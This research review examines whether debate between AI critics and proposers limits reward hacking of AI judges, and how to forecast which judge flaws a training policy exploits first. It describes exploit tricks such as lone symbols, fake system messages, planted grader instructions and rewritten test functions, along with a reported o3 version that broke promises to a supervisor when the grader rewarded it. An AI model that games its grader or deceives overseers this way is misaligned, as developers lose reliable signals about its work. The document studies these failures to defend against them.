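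The MATS critics exploited their judge despite a 768-token limit, so keeping texts short doesn't guarantee honest debate. Kenton and colleagues point out that the MATS model had nearly mastered its problems before training began. A critic in that situation finds few real errors and has to win mostly with false objections. In the DeepMind runs, about a quarter of the proposer's answers were wrong even when it was at its best, so critics were still rewarded for honest criticism.

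It is also unclear whether the method would work on tasks without a checkable answer, such as open-ended research, which most need an AI judge. A persuasive false objection may be harder to reject when there is no calculation to check it against. For these tasks, the researchers suggest replacing the ground truth with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. This is risky, because policies in experiments by Liu and colleagues learned tricks that also worked on the stronger judge.

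### Prevention or delay

The most serious objection to the main result is that the proposer was trained more slowly in debate than in the baseline. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues set the learning rate for debate to a quarter of the baseline's. They also used only half of each debate batch to train the proposer's solution, compared with the whole batch in the baseline. The proposer would therefore have learned to exploit the judge more slowly even if the critic had contributed nothing.

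The difference could be large. If the runs were equally long and progress was proportional to the learning rate, a complete debate run would take the proposer about as far as the first 25% of a baseline run. If halving the proposer's share of the batch also halved its progress, it would get about as far as the first 12.5%. In the baseline, impersonation did not reach 90% until 30% of the way through the run.

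The coding experiments in *SimHack* make this a realistic concern, because changing the learning rate changed how many training steps it took for at least half of a policy's outputs to exploit a loophole. However, those tasks used automatic checks instead of an AI judge, and the number of steps also varied between runs with identical settings.

A single-player run with the lower learning rate and half the batch would test the objection directly, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include one. The results with the weakened judge don't settle it either, because adding a rebuttal made the judge more stable but also cut the share of the batch that trained the first solution from a half to about a third.

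Slower training doesn't easily explain the whole difference, however. If it did, accuracy should have risen to about the baseline's peak and then fallen, only more slowly. Instead it peaked higher and stayed level for the remaining 60% of the run. The researchers also paired proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of the run and the proposer after about 40%, so they don't appear to have been slowly learning new strategies throughout. But a lower learning rate can itself produce a higher and flatter peak, so this evidence is only suggestive.

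The judge did worse when the critic had been told to mislead it. If those debates used the same training settings, this is some further evidence that the content of the critiques affected the verdicts and that the critic did more than slow the proposer down.

Even so, debate did not fully protect the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the judge's MCC declined at a similar rate in two-turn debates with the standard judge and in three-turn debates with the weakened one. Debate therefore delayed reward hacking in these runs, probably in part because of the critic, but the runs don't show that it would prevent hacking over longer training or at the baseline's learning rate.

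## Best-of-n debate as a substitute for training

The DeepMind and MATS experiments needed full training runs, whose results can depend as much on the learning rate as on the rules of the debate. Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to compare debate formats with less compute before training with any of them. In a 2026 study, it replaced training with best-of-n selection for each player and measured the effect on proposer accuracy.

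Khan and colleagues had also used selection to strengthen debaters, as had Kenton and colleagues in 2024. Neither group searched one player's possible replies while optimizing the other, and both measured judge accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Arcadia Alignment instead let the proposer write its own solutions, as it would in training.

### How nested selection works

For each question, the debater model writes 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution. The judge reads each solution-critique pair and answers "yes" if it judges the solution correct and "no" if not. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The method then selects among the critiques first and the solutions second.

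1. For each solution, the critic's best-of-*m* selection favours the critiques that leave it with the lowest scores.
2. The average score under that selection becomes the solution's value.
3. The proposer's best-of-*n* selection favours the solutions with the highest values.
4. Proposer accuracy is the probability that the selected solution is correct.

In debates with a rebuttal, the model also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, and selection favours the ones that raise the score.

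The researchers don't need to sample again for each value of *n*. If the items in a pool of *N* are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the best of *n* random draws is the item ranked *r* with probability

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second removes the cases in which every draw ranks below *r*. In a pool of 50, best-of-10 picks the top solution about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw.

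A small tree with invented scores shows how the players interact. The model has written a correct solution, A, and a polished but wrong solution, B, with two critiques of each.

| | Solution A (correct) | Solution B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no critique | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Score after the weaker critique | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Score after the stronger critique | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Value with an unoptimized critic | 0.70 | 0.60 |
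| Value with a best-of-2 critic | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Without a critic, the incorrect solution, B, scores higher than the correct one, A. Best-of-2 picks the higher-scoring solution three-quarters of the time, so proposer accuracy falls from 50% to 25%. An unoptimized critic uses either critique equally often, which puts A ahead and raises accuracy to 75%. A best-of-2 critic uses the stronger critique three-quarters of the time. This doubles A's lead, but accuracy stays at 75% because best-of-2 selection depends only on which solution scores higher.

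Optimizing the critic can also do harm. Suppose one critique of A left it with a score of 0.98, and another, which raised a false but convincing objection, left it with 0.25. A would still narrowly beat B with an unoptimized critic, but a best-of-2 critic would lower A's value to 0.43, and B would win.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the values, so it also would not show the benefit of a critic that speeds up training by widening the gap between those values.

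### Adding a critic and a rebuttal

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters, with its private reasoning turned off, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B as judge. They covered only 28 questions, drawn from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved on more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

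When only the proposer was optimized and there was no critic, its win rate generally rose by more than 20 percentage points. On ARC-AGI-1, accuracy also rose by about 20 points. But on LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell as the win rate rose, so the proposer was overfitting to the judge. The overfitting was already visible at best-of-10, which moves a policy only 1.4 nats from its starting point.

Adding a critic undid most of the damage. On LiveCodeBench and miniF2F, the proposer won less often and was right more often. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on miniF2F it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate. A Lean proof can fail because it cites a lemma that doesn't exist, and a judge limited to a one-word answer may be unable to check whether the lemma exists. In that case, the rebuttal may just give the proposer another chance to persuade the judge.

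Debate also adds text, and extra text alone might improve accuracy. To test this, the researchers gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal together, with no debate. The longer budget improved its accuracy on all three benchmarks, but debate did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On miniF2F, the extra thinking helped more than debate.

The broad pattern held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet got right only some of the time. On LiveCodeBench, letting the judge reason before answering made little difference, except that the proposer without a critic became more accurate. But the samples are very small. With ten LiveCodeBench questions, one question going from always wrong to always right raises the average by 10 points.

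### Why stronger critics added so little

Optimizing the critic or the rebuttal made almost no difference to average accuracy compared with just including it. Arcadia Alignment treats this result as inconclusive. Weak selection of critiques can't reorder the solutions much. Strong selection can, but it relies on a few extreme critiques from a finite pool, so the estimates get noisier as the expected effect grows.

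The effect of optimizing the critic also varied by question. It helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions because stronger critics were better at finding a numerical counterexample. On another question, no critic could find one, and optimization made the result worse.

One of the published examples raises a further doubt about what makes a critic "stronger". The problem asks for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer guessed a formula from a single sample. In one critique, the critic tested small cases and found only apparent matches, which left the judge's score at 0.59. In another, the critic tested a network with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the right answer was 4. The score fell to zero.

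The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach one end and then an average of four to reach the other. The formula is wrong, and the critic picked an input that exposes the error, but the critic's own calculation was also wrong. The judge accepted a correct conclusion supported by a faulty argument. A critic optimized against this judge could learn that such calculations win whether or not the conclusion is true.

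The critics may also have been weaker than they needed to be. Without private reasoning, a critic often raised several mistaken objections before it reached a real flaw, and by then the judge was less likely to accept it.

In a follow-up analysis, a commenter separated two ways extra critiques can help. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of each solution's value, had a large effect. Searching for the most damaging critique had very little effect, except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal.

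The null result should be read differently because the "unoptimized" critic in these experiments was already a panel of 50 critiques. If the critiques were independent, averaging 50 of them would cut the random variation in the score to about a seventh of that from a single critique. A training run that samples one critique per solution would have a noisier reward, although the noise would partly cancel out over many updates.

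### Comparison with the DeepMind runs

In the best-of-n study, a critic reduced the proposer's exploitation of the judge. The main result of Kenton and colleagues' training runs was in the same direction.

It was also roughly right about rebuttals. In training, they helped only with DeepMind's weakened judge, which resembled Arcadia Alignment's one-word judge.

The finding on critic optimization is harder to reconcile with results from training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, training only the proposer in debate with a frozen critic did no better than the single-player baseline, which suggests that a prompted critic is not enough.

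Both results could be true, for example if Arcadia Alignment's prompts supplied some of what DeepMind's critic had to learn. Those prompts forbade the critic from conceding and told it to give a concrete failing input if it could. DeepMind's critics often conceded early in training and rarely did so later, so a frozen critic might have kept conceding.

Repeated training also lets a proposer adapt to whatever a frozen critic overlooks. In the best-of-n study, the model wrote all its solutions before any critique existed, so selection could favour solutions that escaped criticism but could not produce more of them. Arcadia Alignment suggests that an optimized critic may become useful only once the proposer starts to exploit the prompted debate. Some of its accuracy curves began to bend downwards at the highest levels of selection.

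The null result is therefore a poor reason to freeze the critic in a real run. It also did not show how badly an unrestricted critic can behave. DeepMind's critics came to dominate when they had no word limit, whereas Arcadia Alignment asked for critiques of one to three paragraphs and could select only from those it had sampled.

Too many other things differ between the two studies for either a success or a failure of prediction to be decisive.

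| | Best-of-n study | DeepMind training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs | Competition-style mathematics |
| Debaters | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no private reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with private reasoning |
| Judge's score | Token probabilities from one answer | Average of eight votes |
| Critic's instructions | Never concede | Confirm correct solutions, or make the strongest case against every solution |
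| Questions used to measure accuracy | The same ones used for selection | Held-out ones |
| Training of the two roles | None | One model learns both |

A direct test would use the same models, prompts, judge and questions for best-of-n selection and for training. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its measure with full training runs.

### Does best-of-n approximate reinforcement learning?

Researchers had already disagreed about this in a 2024 online exchange about using best-of-n to make debaters more persuasive. One commenter had expected the debaters to train on the judge's gradients, as one network trains against another in a generative adversarial network. The commenter thought the result would generalise much less without gradients, although working without them did resemble having a human judge.

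One respondent called best-of-n a really good approximation of what happens in reinforcement learning. Another accepted it as a reasonable stand-in for moderate amounts of training but expected real training to apply far more pressure and produce a wider spread of Elo ratings.

Arcadia Alignment considers a similar objection, that best-of-n uses only about as many samples as one training step, while training takes many steps. It replies that a single step changes a policy's outputs only slightly, because the update has to pass through the weights, while selection changes them immediately. The researchers take the large rise in win rates and the overfitting at best-of-10 as signs that the optimisation pressure was in the right range. They expect the slope of accuracy against win rate to carry over to training better than the final accuracy will. But even the slope may not carry over, since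 Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n for the same true gain.

They also claim that good results under selection are necessary, though not sufficient, for training to work. That claim may be too strong. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, best-of-4 selection did not clearly improve judge accuracy, yet a later study found that training with debate reduced reward hacking. This suggests that a poor result under light selection shouldn't rule out a protocol, though it isn't a strict counterexample because the two studies used different tasks and measures.

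Some recent evidence suggests that best-of-n selection can predict the effects of training. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the share of mathematics problems a model solved on its first attempt, but raised the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts by only 0.4 percentage points. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes, and a large enough best-of-n test would have found nearly all of those solutions.

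*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found something similar across 318 training runs. Reward rose faster when outputs for the same prompt varied more in score, and it levelled off around the best score among several samples from the starting model. An equation with one constant, fitted on a single run, predicted the gain in each part of the reward with a correlation of 0.79. It predicted gains better than the best-of-several score alone, because that score doesn't show how quickly training approaches it.

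Best-of-n selection seems able to imitate "moderate amounts of training" as long as the pool contains the outputs that training will favour. But debate studies usually use small pools, and the outputs that matter most for oversight may be too rare to appear in them.

### Rare outputs

If one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that the judge always accepts, a pool of 50 solutions has about a 0.5% chance of including it. Even the 1,400 solutions sampled across all 28 questions have only about a 13% chance of including it, and it would then probably appear for only one question.

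Training can make such a trick common. *Beam Model Technical Report* models a behaviour's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else, as rising at a rate proportional to the behaviour's reward advantage, measured in standard deviations within a group of outputs. If that advantage stays constant, going from 1% of outputs to 50% takes a rise of 4.6 in log-odds, and going from 0.01% to 50% takes 9.2. A trick that starts out 100 times rarer takes about twice as long to reach half of all outputs.

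Training can reinforce a trick that fools the judge only after the policy produces it. At 256 outputs per step, a trick that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would appear about once every 39 steps, so when it first appears is partly luck. A small best-of-n pool can miss it, and it can first appear at very different times in two training runs.

### Tricks that work on every question

Training can reinforce a trick that is too weak to decide which sample best-of-n selects on any one question. Suppose a confident closing note adds 0.05 to the judge's score on every question, while a different approach adds 0.2 on each question. Best-of-n will mostly select for those approaches. But training updates one set of weights on all the questions, so the small rewards for the note add up, and the policy can then use it on questions it has never seen.

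Arcadia Alignment calls such tricks "universal judge-hacking" behaviours. The invented approval in DeepMind's single-player runs is an example.

Training can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to separate two causes of change in a population, selection (individuals with a trait have more offspring) and transmission (offspring differ from their parents). In a language model, selection makes a trait more common if outputs with that trait tend to earn more reward, even if the trait didn't cause the higher reward.

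The experiment tracked features of a model's internal activations over 20 GRPO updates on school mathematics, with each feature's scores held fixed so that only selection could change its average. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether its average rose or fell, but the size and course of the change varied. A best-of-n study could measure the same initial correlation by comparing selected outputs with rejected ones. This would give a first estimate of which traits training will favour, but not of how much they will change.

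The most general strategy, which researchers call reward-seeking, is to work out what the grader rewards and provide it. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reward-seeking should prevail over habits that earn reward only in particular tasks. In the model, more diverse training favours reward-seeking, and enough diversity can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare. On a log-log plot of diversity against starting probability, the boundary where reward-seeking becomes dominant is nearly a straight line, so multiplying diversity by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in starting probability.

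*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a formal framework for such effects. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Best-of-n selection optimizes for each question separately, so adding more kinds of question can't give a general strategy this advantage.

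### Changes in what the model responds to

Training, unlike best-of-n selection, can change how the model responds to its situation, including what it does when it thinks the grader and its developer want different things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure this. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and the developer prefers another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are reversed. If *f* is one of the styles, the "grader gap" is

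rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the developer prefers it.

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader over the developer. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may suspect a test and give the answer it thinks the tester wants. Using two opposite beliefs also cancels out the effect of documents that merely bring a coding style to the model's attention.

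They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and the developer, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

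The change also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. Højmark and colleagues report how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

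The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

To check the method, they tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

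None of these models were trained through debate, so the results don't show that debate makes a model seek reward. But a debater's reward in training is the judge's vote, which gives it a reason to learn what the judge votes for. Best-of-n can select answers that please the judge even when the model isn't trying to please it, so it can't show whether training would make the model try, or how the trained debater would then behave with a different judge or no judge.

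Measuring accuracy during a training run might not reveal it either, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can give identical answers as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues point out that the usual remedy, adding training examples where the two should differ, may fail because a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will earn full reward on those examples too.

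## Forecasting which flaw in a judge a model will exploit

Best-of-n selection can only reveal tricks that appear in the sampled outputs. Researchers can also look for a judge's flaws directly, by showing it bad answers and counting how many it accepts. But judges often have several flaws, and this test doesn't show which one a policy will learn to use. In late 2026, two groups made forecasts before training and then trained models to check them. Lyu and colleagues forecast which flaw a policy would exploit first, and *SimHack* forecast how many steps would pass before most outputs were hacks.

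### A more accurate judge that failed in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported the puzzle that led to the first of these forecasts. It studied verifiers, which are judges that compare a policy's answer with a known reference answer. On mathematics problems, verifiers made of hand-written rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, for example by failing to match 45° with π/4. To recover those correct answers, Huang and colleagues had a small language model check again every answer the rules rejected.

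One judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and another was a copy of it fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of sound judgments. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, the original model accepted 49% of the correct ones, and the fine-tuned copy accepted 62%. Of the answers the fine-tuned copy accepted, 73% were correct, compared with 68% for the original.

In training, the fine-tuned verifier did worse than the original model. A 7B policy trained with the original model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% at best with the fine-tuned verifier and 55.0% with rules alone. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while the answers got worse, according to GPT-4o, which was used as a gold judge. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. On science questions, a policy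 trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored 35.9%, down slightly from 36.4% before training.

Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of junk answer. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 18.8% of them on average and the original 12.3%, so both had serious flaws. The original accepted random characters about twice as often as the fine-tuned verifier, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspected the policy wasn't capable enough to find the original's weaknesses.

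A third verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out reasoning. It accepted only 0.4% of junk answers, and when a policy trained against it, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a junk answer more text to influence. Liu and colleagues had found reasoning judges harder to exploit on open-ended instructions, but those judges had no reference answer.

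### Counting the mistakes a judge will reward

Lyu and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that a policy first exploits the flaw with the highest exposure (propensity times false-positive rate). Suppose 4% of a policy's outputs are a lone "{" and the judge accepts this on 63% of problems. In a training step with 256 outputs, the policy would produce the symbol about 10 times and be rewarded for it about 6.5 times. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that makes up only 0.3% of outputs, would be rewarded about 0.7 times per step. Under this explanation, the policy would exploit the "{" first, even though the judge accepts the other trick more often.

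Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 families of degenerate answer, 13 of them taken from Huang and colleagues. Some contain only punctuation or random characters. Others contain a claim to be correct with no working, an imitation of a system message, or an instruction telling the grader what verdict to return. One is only an opening phrase, such as "Thought process:". They chose one typical string from each family and measured how often each of seven judges accepted it on 471 problems. The judges had between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters, and all of them saw the reference answer.

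The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced such answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues raised its propensities by replacing some of the examples in a short round of fine-tuning. They divided the 14 families into three groups, with doses of 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0% of the examples per family. They rotated the doses across the groups to create three starting policies, so that each family appeared once at each dose.

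The rotation matters because a judge's flaws might happen to coincide with a policy's habits, for instance if both favour a certain format. The judge's false-positive rate for a string stayed the same across the three policies while the propensity changed, so the researchers could separate the two effects. They measured the propensities with 4,000 samples, about 5% of the outputs in one training run, and recorded every exposure before training.

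Three of the 36 main runs were controls without seeding. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A family counted as exploited once the share of all outputs that were wrong answers of that kind and accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

### Which flaw came first

The policy exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the main runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, and the one with the highest false-positive rate in only 6.

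| Score measured before training | First flaw identified, main runs | First flaw identified, two-flaw runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy | Cannot rank flaws | Cannot rank flaws | 0.379 |

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in Wang's experiments. Here it is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen flaw that the policy exploited above a randomly chosen flaw that it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Lyu and colleagues calculated it on 24 runs with four of the judges.

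Exposure looks only slightly better than the false-positive rate by AUROC. This is partly because most of the 14 strings rarely fooled the judges, so either score could rule them out. The difference is clearer for predicting which of several plausible flaws the policy will find first. In 5 of the 12 runs, the flaw the policy found first had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

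Lyu and colleagues assumed that a policy would be more likely to exploit a less accurate judge. Their result of 0.379 means the opposite was slightly more common. But the comparison covers only four judges, with accuracies between 0.933 and 0.985, so it doesn't show that accuracy makes a judge easier to exploit. Wang's judges differed more in accuracy, and policies tended to hack the more accurate ones less severely.

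The two-flaw runs are a cleaner test because they changed less of the fine-tuning data. Seeding all 14 families had replaced about a quarter of the examples, so Lyu and colleagues built new starting policies with two seeded flaws each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs that exposure and one of the simpler scores ranked differently. In one run, the judge accepted an unsupported explanation 90% of the time and a claim to have used "advanced algorithms" 61% of the time. But the policy produced the claim 2.1% of the time and the explanation 0.6% of the time, so exposure was about 3.3 for the claim and 1.35 for the explanation. The policy exploited the claim first, at step 60.

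These experiments also help explain the puzzle from Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against both verifiers from that puzzle. On hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original verifier in one. That was the only run in which the original's highest exposure was as large as in the other cases of exploitation.

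The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original on 13%. Huang and colleagues had reported much closer figures, 29.5% and 23.6%, because they averaged over several symbols. A policy needs only one symbol that works, so an average can hide the flaw it exploits. This is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the result of the earlier experiment, because nobody measured how often its 7B policy produced each symbol.

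### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems. The starting model had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. They compared 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in the problem set. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a flaw on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

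GRPO's formula for the advantage suggests why. Let *q* be the share of a group's outputs that the judge accepts, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The average reward is then *q*, and an accepted output is 1 − *q* above it. As *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows, the standard deviation of such rewards is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), so the advantage of an accepted output is

(1 − *q*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)) = √((1 − *q*)/*q*).

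Lyu and colleagues used groups of eight and the sample standard deviation, which divides the squared differences by 7 instead of 8. This makes the standard deviation larger by a factor of √(8/7), and the advantage becomes

√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

If the judge accepts two outputs out of eight, each accepted output gets an advantage of about 1.6. If it accepts five, each gets about 0.7. Few honest attempts succeed on hard problems, so a junk answer that fools the judge gets a larger advantage there and has a larger effect on the policy. Early in training, an accepted junk answer had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones.

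Rejections matter too. If the judge accepts a flaw at rate *f*, the flaw's average advantage is proportional to

(*f* − *q*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)),

so it becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs. The table applies this to a lone "{" with a false-positive rate of 63%, using acceptance rates close to those in the experiment.

| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
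|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs the judge accepts | 20% | 65% |
| Advantage when the judge accepts "{" | 1.87 | 0.69 |
| Advantage when the judge rejects "{" | −0.47 | −1.27 |
| Average advantage of "{" | 1.01 | −0.04 |

On easy problems, an honest attempt is slightly more likely than "{" to earn a reward, so training doesn't push the policy toward "{". This explains the gap better than the factor of 2.6 alone, which would only slow exploitation. Multiplying a flaw's average advantage by its propensity gave an AUROC of 0.993, mainly because this score correctly ranked many flaws with high exposure on easy problems as harmless.

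The Price equation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives the same expression. In that equation, the change in a trait's frequency equals the trait's covariance with reinforcement. If reinforcement is proportional to GRPO's advantage, the covariance for a flaw with propensity *p* is *p* times the flaw's average advantage.

Easy problems don't always protect a judge from being exploited. Prime Intellect, an AI company, trained a 1B model on writing tasks while secretly rewarding the word "silver" (*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, 2026). The model took 38 steps to use the word in half its outputs when it could hardly ever complete the task, and 47 or 51 steps when the task was so easy that it always succeeded. It took 58 or 77 steps on tasks of moderate difficulty, where it could still improve.

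The two results probably differ because the rewards worked differently. In the "silver" experiments, the hidden word earned extra reward even when the model had completed the task. In the mathematics experiments, a correct answer already earned the full reward, so a junk answer could add nothing. Lyu and colleagues also note that their hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, and they didn't repeat the training with problems from one source.

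### Patching one flaw

A developer who knows which flaw a model is likely to exploit first may want to block it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one family of answers. In two of them, the rule blocked the flaw with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same flaw as in the original run. In the other two, the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited. The policy then found another flaw, and exploitation was delayed by only 10 and 20 steps.

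Forecasts based on exposure were right in three of these four runs, while forecasts based on the false-positive rate were wrong in all four. In the run where the exposure forecast was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted flaw 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the starting policy's outputs overall, so the flaw had little advantage over an ordinary attempt, and it never spread.

Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the policy starts exploiting its first flaw. In both runs that seeded "{" and "Thought process:", the policy exploited "{" first, at step 40. By the end it had switched to "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time, compared with 69% for "{". Once most outputs in a group are "{", the average acceptance rate rises towards 69%, and only outputs that the judge accepts more often can become more common. High exposure helps a flaw get exploited early,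 but a high false-positive rate matters more over a long training run, provided that the policy keeps producing the output that exploits the flaw.

### How long a rare flaw takes

Lyu and colleagues also forecast when exploitation would begin. Using the first case of exploitation in each of the 12 main runs, they fitted an equation that is roughly

steps before exploitation = 280/exposure.

At 6.5 rewarded flaws per step, their exact version predicts that exploitation will begin after about 41 steps, with a 90% range from 22 to 76. In the nine later runs where they had identified the right flaw, exploitation always began within the predicted range. In the two-flaw runs, it began at only 62% to 73% of the central estimate.

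This fit may overestimate how long rare flaws take to appear. It implies that a flaw 100 times rarer takes more than 100 times as long, but the log-odds model in *Beam Model Technical Report* predicts a much smaller delay. In a related experiment, Prime Intellect secretly rewarded one word at a time in stories about a forest. At the start, the model used "forgotten" in 7.8% of stories and "copper" in 0.31%. "Copper" was about 25 times rarer but took only about four times as long to reach half of the outputs (45 steps, compared with 11 for "forgotten").

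Lyu and colleagues had too few cases and too narrow a range of exposures to separate the two patterns clearly. The step at which exploitation began had a correlation of −0.84 with exposure and 0.73 with an alternative based on the logarithm of propensity.

The difference matters because natural propensities can be far below the seeded ones. Before seeding, the combined exposure of all 14 families would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every one. At that exposure, the fitted equation gives a delay of more than 10,000 steps. Without seeding, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in 300 steps.

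The policy trained by Huang and colleagues learned its tricks without seeding, in about 450 steps. Each step used 8,192 outputs instead of 256, so an answer as rare as those in the unseeded policy would appear nearly once per step on average. If a model doesn't exploit a rare flaw in a short, small run, a developer can't assume that it won't in a longer or larger one.

### Simulating a whole run

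*SimHack* studies timing by comparing training recipes rather than ranking flaws. A recipe combines a starting policy, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. The study uses 325 reinforcement learning runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters worked on programming problems. The reward came from automatic tests with deliberate loopholes.

In the prompt for the main loophole, the researchers told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its program, but did not show the function. The model could write its own version that was easy to pass, which the environment would then run, and earn the full reward. The researchers defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks.

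Some policies with higher initial hacking rates had a later onset than policies with lower rates, and onset also depended heavily on the training settings. Eight of the recipes started from the same 4B policy, so a forecast based only on its initial hacking rate would have given all eight the same onset.

The simulator tracks the probability that the policy's answer to each problem will be correct, a hack or something else. It stores the chance of a hack as log-odds,

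log(*p*(hack)/*p*(other)) + *Δ*,

where the probabilities come from the starting policy and *Δ* is the change due to training. Correct answers have their own log-odds and their own *Δ*. A simulated training step works as follows.

1. The simulator draws outputs for the problems scheduled at that step, using the current probabilities.
2. It gives each output an advantage, much as GRPO does.
3. From these advantages, it calculates a multiplier *A* and a shift *b* for each behaviour on every problem, including problems not scheduled at that step.
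4. It replaces *Δ* with *Δ* + *η*(*AΔ* + *b*), where *η* depends on the learning rate, and converts the new log-odds back into probabilities.

(The full version also averages recent updates to smooth them.)

Suppose a model's outputs on a problem start at 1% hacks, 39% correct answers and 60% other outputs. If *Δ* for hacking reaches 2 and the log-odds for correct answers don't change, hacks rise to about 7% of outputs. If *Δ* reaches 5, they rise to about 60%.

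The simulator can represent a trick that spreads between problems because *A* and *b* for one problem depend on rewards earned on others. The researchers estimated the strength of these links by fitting the simulator to ten real runs of the 0.6B model under a single recipe, then simulated each of the eight 4B recipes 100 times.

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
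|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to ten small runs | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each 4B recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulation can estimate the median onset of hacking better than five real runs can, because onset varies so much between runs of the same recipe. But one of the eight recipes had an error of exactly zero with both methods, perhaps because hacking never reached half of the outputs and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

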